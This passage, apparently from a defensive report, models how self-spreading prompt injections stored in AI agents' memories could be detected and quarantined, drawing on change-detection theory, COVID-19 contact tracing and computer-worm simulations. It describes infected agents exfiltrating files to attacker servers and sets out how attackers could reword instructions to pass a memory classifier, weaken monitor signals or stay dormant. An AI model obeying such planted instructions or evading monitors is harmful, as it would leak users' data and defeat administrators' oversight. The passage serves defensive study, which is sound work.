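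For example, a clean agent might send a file to an unfamiliar outside address in 1% of its actions and an infected agent in 22%. Each upload scores about 3.1, and every other action scores about −0.24. A clean agent averages about −0.2 per action, so its total keeps falling back to zero, while an infected agent averages about 0.5, so its total climbs. The infected agent's average, D, measures how much information each action gives about the infection.

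If A is the average number of actions between false alarms for a clean agent, the delay in actions is roughly

ln(A)/D

This is an approximation for large A. Setting the threshold at ln(A) guarantees an average of at least A actions between false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, found in simulations that the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

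The table applies the formula to 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. D is 0.5 and b is 0.2 per hour. The last column assumes that every agent stays isolated from the moment of its alarm.

| Average actions between false alarms | Detection delay in actions | Detection delay in hours | False quarantines a day | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 2.2 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
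| 1,000 | 14 | 3.3 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 4.4 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.1 |

Halving the delay from 18 actions to 9 raises the number of false quarantines from 10 a day to 1,000, or one for every agent. It also reduces the average outbreak from about nine agents to two. An administrator who wants only one false quarantine a day has to accept a delay past the threshold. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, 10 a day would take five hours and 1,000 would take 500. Infections are rare, so nearly all of that time would be spent checking clean agents.

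Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example with a much weaker signal. After 500 observations, the average of a noisy series shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112. They point out that 60 observations take two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second. CUSUM would therefore detect an infection sooner in a busy agent than in an idle one, although the busy agent probably also spreads it faster.

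A different algorithm working from the same data cannot do much better than Page's test. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden compared the worst-case average delays of detectors with the same average time between false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he chose the worst case because no detector has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. He proved that when false alarms are rare, the worst-case delay of Page's test is close to the shortest possible. Halme and Koivunen report that George Moustakides later proved the test exactly optimal by this standard.

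The administrators can therefore shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms or giving the monitor more informative data. With a D of 1 instead of 0.5, the delay at 10 false quarantines a day would fall from 18 actions to 9. With a D of 0.05, it would be 184 actions, or nearly two days. D is zero while a stored instruction lies dormant.

The optimality results also assume that the monitor knows in advance how an infected agent behaves and that successive actions are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The attacker decides what an infected agent does and can lower D by making it behave more like a clean one. The figures in the table are therefore close to the best such a monitor could achieve, and a real one would probably be slower.

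Lorden's standard penalizes each extra action of delay equally, which seems wrong for an infection that grows exponentially. Halme and Koivunen describe a version by H. Vincent Poor in which the penalty for delay multiplies with each step, as it may when a fault sets off a cascade in a power grid or communication network. The best detector is then CUSUM with a small constant added at every step. For the agents in the table, the outbreak grows by about 5% between actions, so the constant is about 0.05. An infected agent already adds an average of 0.5 per step, so the adjustment changes little.

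Reading every action of every agent may also be too expensive. Halme and Koivunen note that watching a smaller share of the data lengthens the delay, but that a monitor can recover part of the lost time by choosing which streams to watch as the evidence comes in. It might check most agents occasionally and closely follow those whose totals are rising.

### Quarantine with automatic release

The harm from false alarms also depends on how long each quarantine lasts. A thousand false quarantines a day would be tolerable if each lasted a minute. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) describes a defence based on this idea. The defence cuts off a computer as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious and reconnects it after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. It can cut the computer off again if it still looks suspicious.

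In their model, an infected computer circulates for an average time of 1/λ₁ before an alarm and then spends a time T in quarantine. At any moment, the share of infected computers in quarantine is about

p₁ = λ₁T/(1 + λ₁T)

The same formula, with the false-alarm rate λ₂ in place of λ₁, gives p₂, the share of healthy computers that are in quarantine. An infection can spread only when both the infected computer and the healthy one are connected, so quarantine multiplies the spread rate by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

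Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes in January 2003. Their simulation had 75,000 vulnerable computers, ten of them infected at the start. An infected computer could spread the worm for 5 seconds on average before an alarm put it in quarantine for 10 seconds. Two thirds of the infected computers were therefore in quarantine at any time, and the worm spread at a third of its normal speed. In the simulation, it took over six minutes to infect half the computers, compared with about two minutes without quarantine.

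Each healthy computer had two false alarms a day and lost only 20 seconds of connection. If it had waited an hour for an inspection after each alarm, it would have been offline for about 8% of the day.

But automatic release also lets the worm survive. In this simulation, an infected computer infected 0.07 others per second while nearly all were still vulnerable. If the system had permanently isolated each one after 5 seconds, it would have infected only 0.35 others on average (R = 0.35), and the worm would have died out. With release after 10 seconds, the worm eventually infected every vulnerable computer. The quarantine only delayed the infections, so somebody had to clean or protect the computers during the delay.

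Zou and colleagues also found that quarantine raises the epidemic threshold when staff remove infected computers during the outbreak. They express this threshold as the number of vulnerable computers a worm needs for a large outbreak. With removal after 100 seconds on average, quarantine raised this number by a factor of 2.8, equivalent to reducing R from 7.0 to 2.5. By the final-size equation, the worm would still reach about 89% of the computers. If staff removed only computers in quarantine, which Zou and colleagues consider more realistic, R would be 3.8.

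The same method, with a four-hour quarantine after each alarm, would slow an infection among the 1,000 agents in the table. With a detector that averages 10,000 actions between false alarms, the outbreak would double about every 6 hours instead of every 3.5, and about two clean agents would be offline at any time. With an average of 100 actions between false alarms, the doubling time would be 10.5 hours, but one clean agent in seven would be offline. These doubling times are slightly shorter than those given by the formula for p₁, which assumes that the outbreak hardly grows during one quarantine. Zou and colleagues saw the same effect when they tripled both the quarantine time and the time between alarms. The formula predicted no change, but the worm spread a little faster.

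The model gives every computer the same alarm rates and keeps the detector's sensitivity fixed. The paper suggests that a better system would become more sensitive, and quarantine computers for longer, as an outbreak worsened. Administrators of agents could accept 10 false quarantines a day in normal times and switch to the more sensitive setting after the first confirmed infection. A thousand false quarantines would be very disruptive if they happened every day, but perhaps acceptable for a single day.

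### Where to look for a poisoned memory

The delay also depends on when a monitor checks. A harmful instruction becomes visible when the agent stores it, when the agent retrieves it for a later task, when the agent acts on it, and finally when somebody outside notices the result. For Ana's assistant in the earlier example, these moments fall as follows, assuming a client's complaint led the administrator to look on day 6.

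| Where somebody notices | Delay after infection | Other assistants infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the instruction | None | 0 |
| The assistant retrieves it to write a report | 2 days | 0 |
| The assistant saves the infected report | 2 days | 0 |
| A client complains about the assistant's work | 6 days | 2 |

A check at the moment of storage can stop the agent from becoming infected, so it lowers b instead of shortening the delay. If it blocked 90% of attempts at random, the threshold delay would rise from 5 hours to 50. Blocking an attempt also raises an alarm before the agent can do any harm, and the poisoned file responsible is usually the one the agent has just read.

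A check at retrieval comes later, but it covers entries that were already in memory when the administrators installed it. It may run only just before the agent acts, so it has to stop the task, not just report it. The administrators could also search every agent's memory on a schedule. If they search each one every 24 hours, at staggered times, a search reaches an infection after 12 hours on average, and R is 2.4. To bring R down to 1, they would have to search every 10 hours and recognise every infection.

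Little time may remain once the agent has acted. In the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the middle half of the generation intervals ran from 7 to 16 time steps, but typically only about three of those steps came after the agent had written the infected file. A monitor that reacted to the file would therefore have missed most of the interval, but could still have acted before another assistant opened the file.

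Some actions are much easier to recognise than others. In the same paper's main experiments, 96% to 100% of infected agents also sent at least one file to a server that the attacker controlled. A clean office assistant might rarely contact an unfamiliar server, so a monitor that watched for this would have a high D. The administrators could also block such uploads or ask the user to confirm them. These measures would not stop another version of the attack that the researchers tested, which needed no outside server. It spread less well, but it would leave no such traffic to detect.

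A complaint from outside is the least reliable alarm because it depends on the instruction causing visible harm. An instruction that merely makes an agent prefer one supplier may never cause any.

### A classifier test at the moment of storage

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a check that runs when an agent stores a memory. The researchers used Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. They gave it the agent's complete list of memories and asked whether the list showed signs of an injected instruction. A probability of at least 0.5 counted as a warning.

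Among the main test cases, the classifier flagged all 104 infected lists, each with a score of at least 0.98, and none of the 104 clean lists, which all scored 0.04 or less. It also flagged all 12 lists in which another language model had reworded the instructions.

However, the clean lists were easy to tell apart from instructions because they contained only facts and preferences. The researchers therefore added 24 legitimate entries phrased as instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before placing an order. The classifier flagged all 24. When the researchers changed the question to whether an instruction appeared to come from someone other than the user, the classifier flagged only 4 of the 24, all checklists for handling data, and still caught all 104 infected lists.

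Four out of 24 is about 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The researchers also changed the question after seeing the errors and retested it on the same 24 entries, so the rate may be higher on new ones. If each of 1,000 users gave an assistant one lasting instruction a day, a 17% rate would produce about 170 false warnings a day. Each would be far less disruptive than quarantining an agent, because the system could hold back the one entry and ask the user to confirm it.

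The result of 104 out of 104 for infected lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the lists came from a single attack template. Although their goals differed, they are closer to one success repeated 104 times than to 104 independent ones. The researchers had developed the template to spread in a system with no check on memory, so nothing in the process favoured instructions that looked harmless. An attacker who knew about the classifier could keep revising the wording until it passed. The researchers ran 4,002 development jobs to find a template that worked on one of their target models, and a determined attacker might put as much effort into evading a classifier.

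The classifier caught 11 of the 12 other template styles tested, with either question. With the original question, these styles scored much lower than the main template, and one was close to the cut-off. The style it missed stated only the attacker's goal, without an instruction to pass it on, so it could not have spread in the same way. The classifier also missed four out of five false beliefs stored without any instruction. Missing these beliefs matters for the user whose agent holds them, but less for the size of an outbreak.

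These tests do not give a detection rate for an unfamiliar attack, and the misses are unlikely to be random. If every agent uses the same classifier, an instruction that gets past it once will probably get past it again in the next agent. The 50-hour threshold is for a check that blocks 90% of attempts by the same attack. If the check instead blocks 90% of attacks every time and always misses the rest, the attacks it misses would spread as if there were no check, and the threshold for them would still be 5 hours.

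## What human epidemics show about late isolation

Health authorities have used isolation and contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) against many diseases, with uneven results. *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (Zhenjian He, 2020) reports that these measures worked against smallpox and against SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2003, but only partly against foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, and that they would probably fail against influenza.

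### Transmission before symptoms

Much of the difference comes from how many people a patient infects before anyone can tell the patient is ill. Fraser, Riley, Anderson and Ferguson set out this idea after SARS in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004). According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, they studied diseases without a vaccine or treatment and identified three quantities that matter for control: R0, the generation interval, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms.

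Call that share θ. If doctors could isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, only the earlier infections would remain, so

R = θR0

Isolating the sick can therefore work only if θ is below 1/R0. This is the missed-cases formula, assuming perfect isolation at the first symptom. The limit is 67% for an R0 of 1.5, 40% for 2.5 and 29% for 3.5. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* derives the same limit and points out that real isolation always takes some time, so it will also fail for some diseases with θ just below the limit.

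SARS was well under the limit, because most transmission came after symptoms began. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* classes it as a disease in which symptoms can precede infectiousness, so doctors could isolate some patients before they had infected anybody. With COVID-19, people can become infectious before they have symptoms, which may explain why it was so much harder to control. People with influenza can also infect others before they feel ill, and the next patients follow within days, which leaves little time to trace anyone. HIV is the extreme case, because an infected person can feel well for years and infect others throughout, so isolation at the first serious illness would come after most of the transmission.

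For agents, the delay in hours is a better guide than θ, because θ is a share of all the infections an agent would ever cause, and an agent that never recovers has no natural total. In the earlier example with a memory wipe after 15 hours, the limit was a third of all transmission. If the wipe came after ten days, the limit would be about 2%, but the threshold delay would still be 5 hours.

### Simulated delays

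Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 patients. For each patient, their model drew a number of possible infections and a time for each, then cancelled any that fell after the patient's isolation. Traced contacts went into isolation as soon as they had symptoms. Other patients went into isolation after a further delay, which averaged either 3.8 days (from the late stages of SARS in Singapore) or 9.1 days (from the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan). An outbreak counted as controlled if it stayed under 5,000 cases and caused no new infections between weeks 12 and 16.

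In the main scenario, R0 was 2.5, each outbreak began with 20 patients, and 15% of transmission came before symptoms. With 80% of contacts traced, 89% of the simulated outbreaks ended in time when the delay was short, and 31% did when it was long. When the researchers kept the short delay but assumed that 10% of infected people never had symptoms, 37% ended in time. Infections without symptoms lowered the share almost as much as five extra days of delay, because nobody isolated these people or traced the people they had infected.

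Outbreaks with a higher R0 needed much more contact tracing. At an R0 of 1.5, most scenarios were controllable with less than half of contacts traced, and the delay from symptoms to isolation had the largest influence on the outcome. Controlling most outbreaks required tracing more than 70% of contacts at an R0 of 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5.

More than 40% of the outbreaks that began with five patients ended without any tracing. Chance explains much of this. The model assumed that a few patients cause most of the infections, as with SARS. With its settings and an R0 of 2.5, about 64% of patients would infect nobody even if they were not isolated. About 32% of outbreaks with five initial patients would then die out without any isolation, compared with 1% of those with 20.

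The model also assumes that tracers never fall behind. In many scenarios, 25 to 100 people had symptoms in the worst week. If each of 100 patients had 20 contacts, tracers would have to find 2,000 people. In a real outbreak, the delay may therefore lengthen as the number of patients grows.

Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, separated two delays in the response. The testing delay runs from a patient's first symptoms to a positive test and isolation, and the tracing delay runs from the test to the quarantine of the patient's contacts. In their model, unlike Hellewell's, traced contacts stopped infecting others even if they had no symptoms yet. About 40% of transmission came before symptoms, and 20% of infected people never had any. The table gives the share of a diagnosed patient's onward transmission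 that each response prevented when tracers found 80% of infected contacts.

| Testing delay | Isolation only | With tracing after 3 days | With immediate tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 62.4% | 79.9% |
| 1 day | 35.7% | 47.3% | 68.5% |
| 2 days | 23.4% | 33.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 days | 14.2% | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| 5 days | 3.8% | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| 7 days | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

A one-day delay in testing does more harm than a one-day delay in tracing. With no delays, 79.9% of onward infections are prevented. A one-day testing delay lowers that share to 68.5%, while a one-day tracing delay lowers it to 73.9%. During a testing delay, the patient keeps infecting people and tracing cannot start. For agents, this favours detecting the first infected agent sooner over finding the others faster, although the size of the advantage depends on when the infections happen.

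In the best realistic case, with no delays and 80% of both patients and contacts found, R fell from 1.2 to 0.8. With a testing delay of three days or more, even perfect tracing left R above 1. The starting value of 1.2 assumes that people had already reduced their contacts enough to bring R down from 2.5. Kretzschmar and colleagues found that the percentage reductions hardly depend on the starting value, so the 30% cut in the best case would have lowered an R of 2.5 only to about 1.75. Fast tracing was therefore enough to stop the epidemic only because distancing had already brought R close to 1. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly said that tracing has to be fast, but that whether speed is enough depends on what R was beforehand.

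The comparison of phone apps with conventional tracing mixes the effect of tracing with the effect of faster testing. R fell by 17.6% with only 20% of people using an app, and by 2.5% with conventional tracing. But the app scenario assumed immediate tests, while the conventional one assumed a four-day wait. The faster tests probably account for most of the difference, because if a fifth of people have the app, a patient and a contact both have it only 4% of the time, so the app can have traced very few people.

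Other simulations show that containment can fail abruptly as the response slows. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Public Health Measures to Control COVID-19 in China*, introduced four infected people into a population of 2,000. The outcome was similar whether contacts were quarantined immediately or up to four days later, but with a delay of six days more than 500 people were likely to catch the disease. In *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, tracing that took more than five days on average achieved almost nothing, however many contacts were found. These cut-offs are specific to COVID-19, but the sudden change fits the steep part of the final-size curve just past the threshold.

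All these delays apply to individual patients. MacIntyre, Costantino and Kunasekaran (2019), in *Health system capacity in Sydney, Australia*, simulated a release of smallpox in Sydney that initially infected 100 people, and varied the time before any response began. If the authorities isolated 95% of patients, the epidemic reached 528 cases when the response began on day 15, 819 on day 20 and 1,949 on day 30. If they isolated only half of the patients but began on day 15, it reached 886 cases, nearly as few as when they isolated 95% but began on day 20.

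But isolation alone could not have achieved this. The overall reproduction number was 4.6, so R would have stayed above 2 with half of the patients never isolated. The response also included tracing 90% of contacts and vaccinating people around each case. The nearest equivalent to this vaccination for agents would be a filter that administrators install first on the agents closest to the infected ones.

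### Faster isolation in China

Simulation results depend on the assumptions behind them, so it matters whether real outbreaks behave the same way. Two laboratory escapes of smallpox in Birmingham, England, suggest that they do. As *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* recounts, Britain had already eliminated the disease by the first escape, in 1966, and nobody recognised it until around the 45th case. The paper estimates that once about nine people had been infected, the outbreak was almost certain not to die out by chance. In 1978, the authorities quickly isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and the outbreak went no further. Two outbreaks are limited evidence, and they may have differed in other ways. But the doctors of 1966 were slow to recognise smallpox because they were not expecting it, and a monitor may likewise be slow to recognise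 an instruction it has never seen.

*Serial interval of SARS-CoV-2 was shortened over time by nonpharmaceutical interventions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers far more data, with 677 pairs of COVID-19 patients in mainland China, outside Hubei province, where one person had infected the other and both knew when their symptoms began. The time between those two dates is the serial interval, which epidemiologists often use in place of the generation interval because people rarely know when they caught a disease.

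The mean serial interval was 7.8 days when the first patient of the pair fell ill between 9 and 22 January 2020, and 2.6 days when the first patient fell ill between 30 January and 13 February. It was 3.3 days when the first patient was isolated sooner than the median and 6.8 days when the first patient was isolated later. Each day of earlier isolation shortened the interval by about 0.7 days.

The interval shortened because early isolation prevents the last infections a patient would have caused and leaves the early ones, not because the virus was spreading faster. The same would happen in the office example from the first section. Ana's assistant had generation intervals of three, five and nine days, an average of 5.7. If the administrator had also deleted its report on day 7, Dev's assistant would not have been infected and the average would have been four days. An administrator who measures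 generation intervals while a team is isolating agents will therefore underestimate the intervals of an uncontrolled outbreak.

This is good evidence that isolation removed late transmission, but much weaker evidence about how many infections it prevented, because the average serial interval does not measure that number. China also suspended travel and kept people apart in the same weeks. Isolation delay accounted for up to 51.5% of the daily variation in the serial interval, and other measures for roughly another 16%, but these are correlations. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset* found that a larger share of transmission came before symptoms once the measures were in place, which is consistent with isolation removing late transmission. It drew partly on similar reports from Chinese health commissions, so it is not a fully independent check.

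### An accidental delay in England

A computer fault in England came closer to an experiment. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, some files of positive test results failed to load into the national contact tracing system. The fault, widely known as the Excel error, affected 15,861 cases. These patients received their results and advice to isolate as usual, and only their contact tracing started late.

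In China, the patients isolated late may have differed from the others in ways that also affected transmission. The fault in England created what researchers call a natural experiment, because it was not specific to any testing site, region or group of people. Patients whose records went missing should therefore have been much like other patients tested on the same days, which makes a later difference between the two groups easier to attribute to the delay.

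Fetzer and Graeber studied the delayed cases in *Does contact tracing work?* (2020), using public figures for whole areas. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* that the study found a drastic rise in infections and deaths in the areas with the most delayed cases. The study estimated a total of over 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. That is about eight additional infections for every delayed case, which would have to include several later generations of transmission.

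Findlater and colleagues instead compared individual people, 15,285 of the delayed cases and 43,742 others from the same days. The median time from test to tracing was six days in the delayed group and three in the other. The researchers expected the delay to matter mainly for contacts of contacts, because late tracing could do little about the people a patient had already infected, but those people might infect others before anyone warned them.

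There was a small difference outside the household, where 7.9% of contacts of contacts caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. That amounts to about 28 extra infections among the 1,388 people concerned. Most reported contacts lived in the same household, where isolation helps less, and across all contacts of contacts the figures were 5.8% and 5.7%. Hospital admissions and deaths showed no clear difference, although there were too few deaths to rule one out.

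Findlater and colleagues give reasons to think the area-level estimate is too high. Infections were already rising at the time, faster in some regions than in others. Fetzer and Graeber also counted everyone tested between 20 and 27 September as affected, which does not match the list of delayed cases.

But 28 is surely too low. The tracing records link each delayed case to only about 0.2 later cases, at a time when infections were rising and R must have been above 1, so most transmission is missing from the records. The delay made the gap worse, because tracers reached 51% of the delayed patients' contacts, compared with 58% of other patients' contacts. The comparison group had also waited three days, so the study measured the harm of adding further delay to a system that was already slow. In the model by Kretzschmar and colleagues, quick tracing prevents less transmission when the process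 starts later.

The wider evidence on contact tracing is also unsettled. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rated it inconclusive. Twelve of its thirteen studies were models, and the other, a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, did not suggest a benefit. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, concluded that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts. It rated the certainty of the observational evidence very low, so this deadline comes largely from models.

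### From patients to agents

The lesson about missed cases applies most directly to AI agents. In Hellewell's model, a few undetected infections did great damage even though infected people recover, and most of the human models also assume that nobody catches the disease twice during the outbreak. Agents don't recover on their own or gain lasting immunity, so missing an infected agent is likely to do more harm than missing an infected person.

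Quarantine before symptoms appear also applies to AI agents, and *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* explains why it is efficient. Undetected infections are most likely to be among the contacts of known patients, so tracing focuses the effort on them and leaves everyone else alone. If tracing is too slow, the authorities can close off a whole group. In *Controlling COVID-19 outbreaks in the correctional setting*, Bretaña, Kwon and colleagues (2024) simulated 33 Australian prisons and found that promptly locking down prisons with infected inmates was among the most effective single measures. Inmates could still move around inside a locked-down prison. Similarly, an administrator could stop a team's agents from sharing files with other teams while letting them keep working together.

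The delays in days do not carry over to networks of agents, because an assistant can place one file where hundreds of others will read it, and they may all do so within minutes. Patients can also warn their contacts, which an infected agent has no reason to do. Findlater and colleagues suggest that some people in England told their contacts about a positive test before the tracers called, which would have reduced the harm from the fault.

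Agents are easier to examine than people, however. The standard laboratory test for COVID-19 often misses an infection in the first three days because there is little virus to find, whereas a memory check can find the instruction as soon as an agent stores it.

Records could make an even larger difference. Hellewell and colleagues warn that transmission through contaminated objects would make tracing difficult, since nobody records who touches a door handle. Agents can infect each other through shared files in a similar way, but a file system can record every agent that opens a file. Suppose b is 0.2 per hour and each infected agent is detected after T = 10 hours. With isolation alone, R is 2 and a large outbreak reaches 80% of the network. With complete records, administrators could end the outbreak at the first detection by immediately quarantining every agent that received the instruction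 from the first infected agent, directly or through others. On average, about seven agents would have been infected by then.

Incomplete records weaken this quickly. If they cover a share q of transmissions, a recorded chain grows as exp(qbt), and each of its members starts unrecorded chains at a rate (1 − q)b. By the time somebody detects the first agent in a chain, the chain has started an average of

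((1 − q)/q)(exp(qbT) − 1)

others that the records do not show. This number must stay below 1, which requires records of about 80% of transmissions. At 90%, the average outbreak has about 14 agents. If detection took 15 hours instead of 10, the records would have to cover about 94%. Some transmissions will be hard to record at all, for example when a user copies a paragraph from an infected report into an email and a colleague's assistant reads it there.

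## What simulations of computer-worm quarantine show

Long before the question arose for AI agents, network researchers studied how fast quarantine has to be. Computer worms suit this question because a copy starts spreading almost as soon as it arrives, so there is hardly any latent period, and because a simulation can set the isolation delay exactly, which no health authority can do. Moore and colleagues give the most direct answer. Two of their results, 20 minutes for blocking infected machines and two hours for filtering out the worm, illustrated the two clocks in the first section. Both numbers depend on the worm's speed, and the second also depends on the size of the internet.

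### The Code-Red simulations

In the simulations, each infected machine sends 10 probes a second to random internet addresses. There are 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, and 360,000 of them belong to vulnerable machines. A probe that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it immediately. After a fixed reaction time, all other machines receive notice of the infection. With blocking, they then drop all further probes from the infected machine, while with filtering they drop the worm's content, whichever machine sends it.

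Moore and colleagues measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, which they estimated was the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a way to clean up the worm. In the real Code-Red outbreak, most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw that let the worm in. The researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, which only one simulated outbreak in twenty exceeds, rather than the average, which would have hidden the effect of early luck. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but an unlucky run could reach 80%.

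The threshold for blocking can be checked by hand. A random probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability 360,000/2^32, so early in the outbreak each infected machine infects others at a rate of

b = 10 × 360,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.00084 per second

This is one new infection every 1,193 seconds. R is b times the delay, so it reaches 1 when the delay is 19.9 minutes, close to the simulated limit of 20 minutes.

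The delay for filtering is counted once for the whole network. The worm doubles about every 14 minutes, so one infected machine becomes about 420 in two hours on average. The researchers' limit of 1% is 3,600 machines, which leaves some room for faster spread than average or for several infections at the start. The delay for blocking is counted separately for each machine, and a delay of two hours gives an R of 6.

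This sixfold difference in the time available would be smaller in a smaller network. An outbreak takes roughly ln(n)/b to reach n machines, so the time available for filtering depends on how many infections the defenders can tolerate. The threshold for blocking, which isolates agents one at a time, is 1/b whatever the size of the network. If b is 0.2 per hour in a network of 1,000 agents, administrators would have to switch on a filter within about 7 hours of the first infection to have a 95% chance of limiting the outbreak to ten agents, or 1% of the network. That is not much longer than the 5-hour threshold for blocking. If they could accept 100 infected agents, they would have about 18 hours.

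The simulations also assume that the defenders detect every infected machine, each after the same delay. As with agents, missing a few cases would do great damage. If the defenders missed one machine in 72, R would still be 1 for the day even if they blocked the rest instantly.

### Delays longer than 20 minutes

Moore and colleagues add that the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine if the reaction time for blocking were longer than 20 minutes. This does not follow from the model they describe, in which each infected machine can spread the worm only for the length of the reaction time before the others block it permanently. The final-size equation therefore applies, and some vulnerable machines are never infected.

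| Reaction time for blocking | R | Share of vulnerable machines infected in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9 minutes | 1.0 | Threshold |
| 25 minutes | 1.26 | 38% |
| 30 minutes | 1.51 | 59% |
| 45 minutes | 2.26 | 86% |
| 60 minutes | 3.02 | 94% |
| 120 minutes | 6.04 | 99.8% |

The equation agrees with most of what the researchers saw. They report that infections rose dramatically between 20 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that, and that all vulnerable machines were infected at two hours. Their remark about longer delays would be correct if the blocks expired or left some paths open, because infected machines could then keep spreading the worm indefinitely.

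Slides from CAIDA, an internet measurement group where Moore worked, give reaction times of under 25 minutes for blocking and under three hours for filtering to meet a less strict target of 10% infected. The extra hour for filtering is plausible, since infections take about 46 minutes to grow tenfold. The limit for blocking looks too generous. By the final-size equation, a 25-minute delay would let the worm reach 38% of the machines, and the limit for 10% is about 21 minutes. A team that blocks machines individually therefore gains barely any time by accepting ten times as many infections.

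All these limits shorten in proportion as worms get faster. At 100 probes a second, the threshold for blocking is 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues again report a longer limit than the equation gives, with infections held to 10% if blocking starts within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, the threshold for blocking is 12 seconds, and filtering has to start within 2 minutes.

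### Paths without a filter

All these limits assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues therefore ran further simulations on a map of the real internet, using routes from the day Code-Red began to spread. They assigned 338,652 of the machines the worm had infected to the 6,378 networks those machines belonged to. In these simulations, only some networks filtered traffic, and a probe got through if its route avoided them.

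With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks let Code-Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. The provider filters worked better because providers also carried traffic between other networks. The ten largest providers covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines, while three quarters of customer networks covered only 75%. For agents, this suggests filtering first at the file store every team uses, and then at individual agents.

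Against a faster worm, which sent 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold infections below 18%, even with a reaction time of less than a second. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths that stayed open, a figure that counts paths between networks. In their data, 1.1% of paths between individual machines stayed open.

A faster reaction cannot make up for open paths because it changes only the number of machines infected when the filter starts. After that, the worm grows at its unfiltered rate multiplied by the share of paths still open, and nothing in these simulations cleans the infected machines. With 1.1% of paths open, the number of infected machines would roughly double in 24 hours at 10 probes a second and grow by a factor of about 1,800 at 100 probes a second.

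But even that growth, starting from a handful of machines, would not reach the roughly 61,000 that make up 18%. This calculation spreads the open paths evenly over the internet, and they were probably concentrated in a few places. For example, machines inside the same large network could often reach each other without passing a filter, which is probably why the filters covered only 99.3% of the paths between machines even when every network took part. Average coverage can be misleading in an office for the same reason. If administrators filter 99% of file transfers between agents and the other 1% all happen in one team's private folder, that team has no protection.

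Open paths matter less if administrators also isolate infected agents. If the open paths are spread evenly, the threshold for isolation becomes 1/(bu). With b at 0.2 per hour and 5% of paths open (u = 0.05), administrators would have 100 hours to isolate each infected agent, compared with 5 without the filter. A slow search for infected agents can therefore be enough if a filter covers most paths.

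### Slammer

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for people to respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Infections by the earlier Code-Red worm had doubled about every 37 minutes. Code-Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, whereas Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

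The same analysis estimated that each infected machine infected about seven others a minute at first, which gives a threshold delay of 8.6 seconds. That rate is slightly inconsistent with the estimated doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which implies about five infections a minute and a threshold of 12 seconds, but both thresholds are too short for an administrator to have responded in time.

The response to Slammer was quick by ordinary standards, and many sites were filtering the worm's traffic within an hour. The worm was also unusually easy to filter, because its packets were recognisable and used a channel that few important services needed. But Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters were in place, so they reduced the congestion it caused without limiting its spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) concludes that the worm's speed ruled out any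 human response. Microsoft had released a fix six months before the outbreak, so owners could have protected their machines.

Slammer was easy to notice because infected machines kept sending copies until networks failed. The researchers estimate that if the worm had stopped sending copies after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The same problem could arise with AI agents if an instruction spread quickly and then lay dormant in their memories.

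### A limit on contacts

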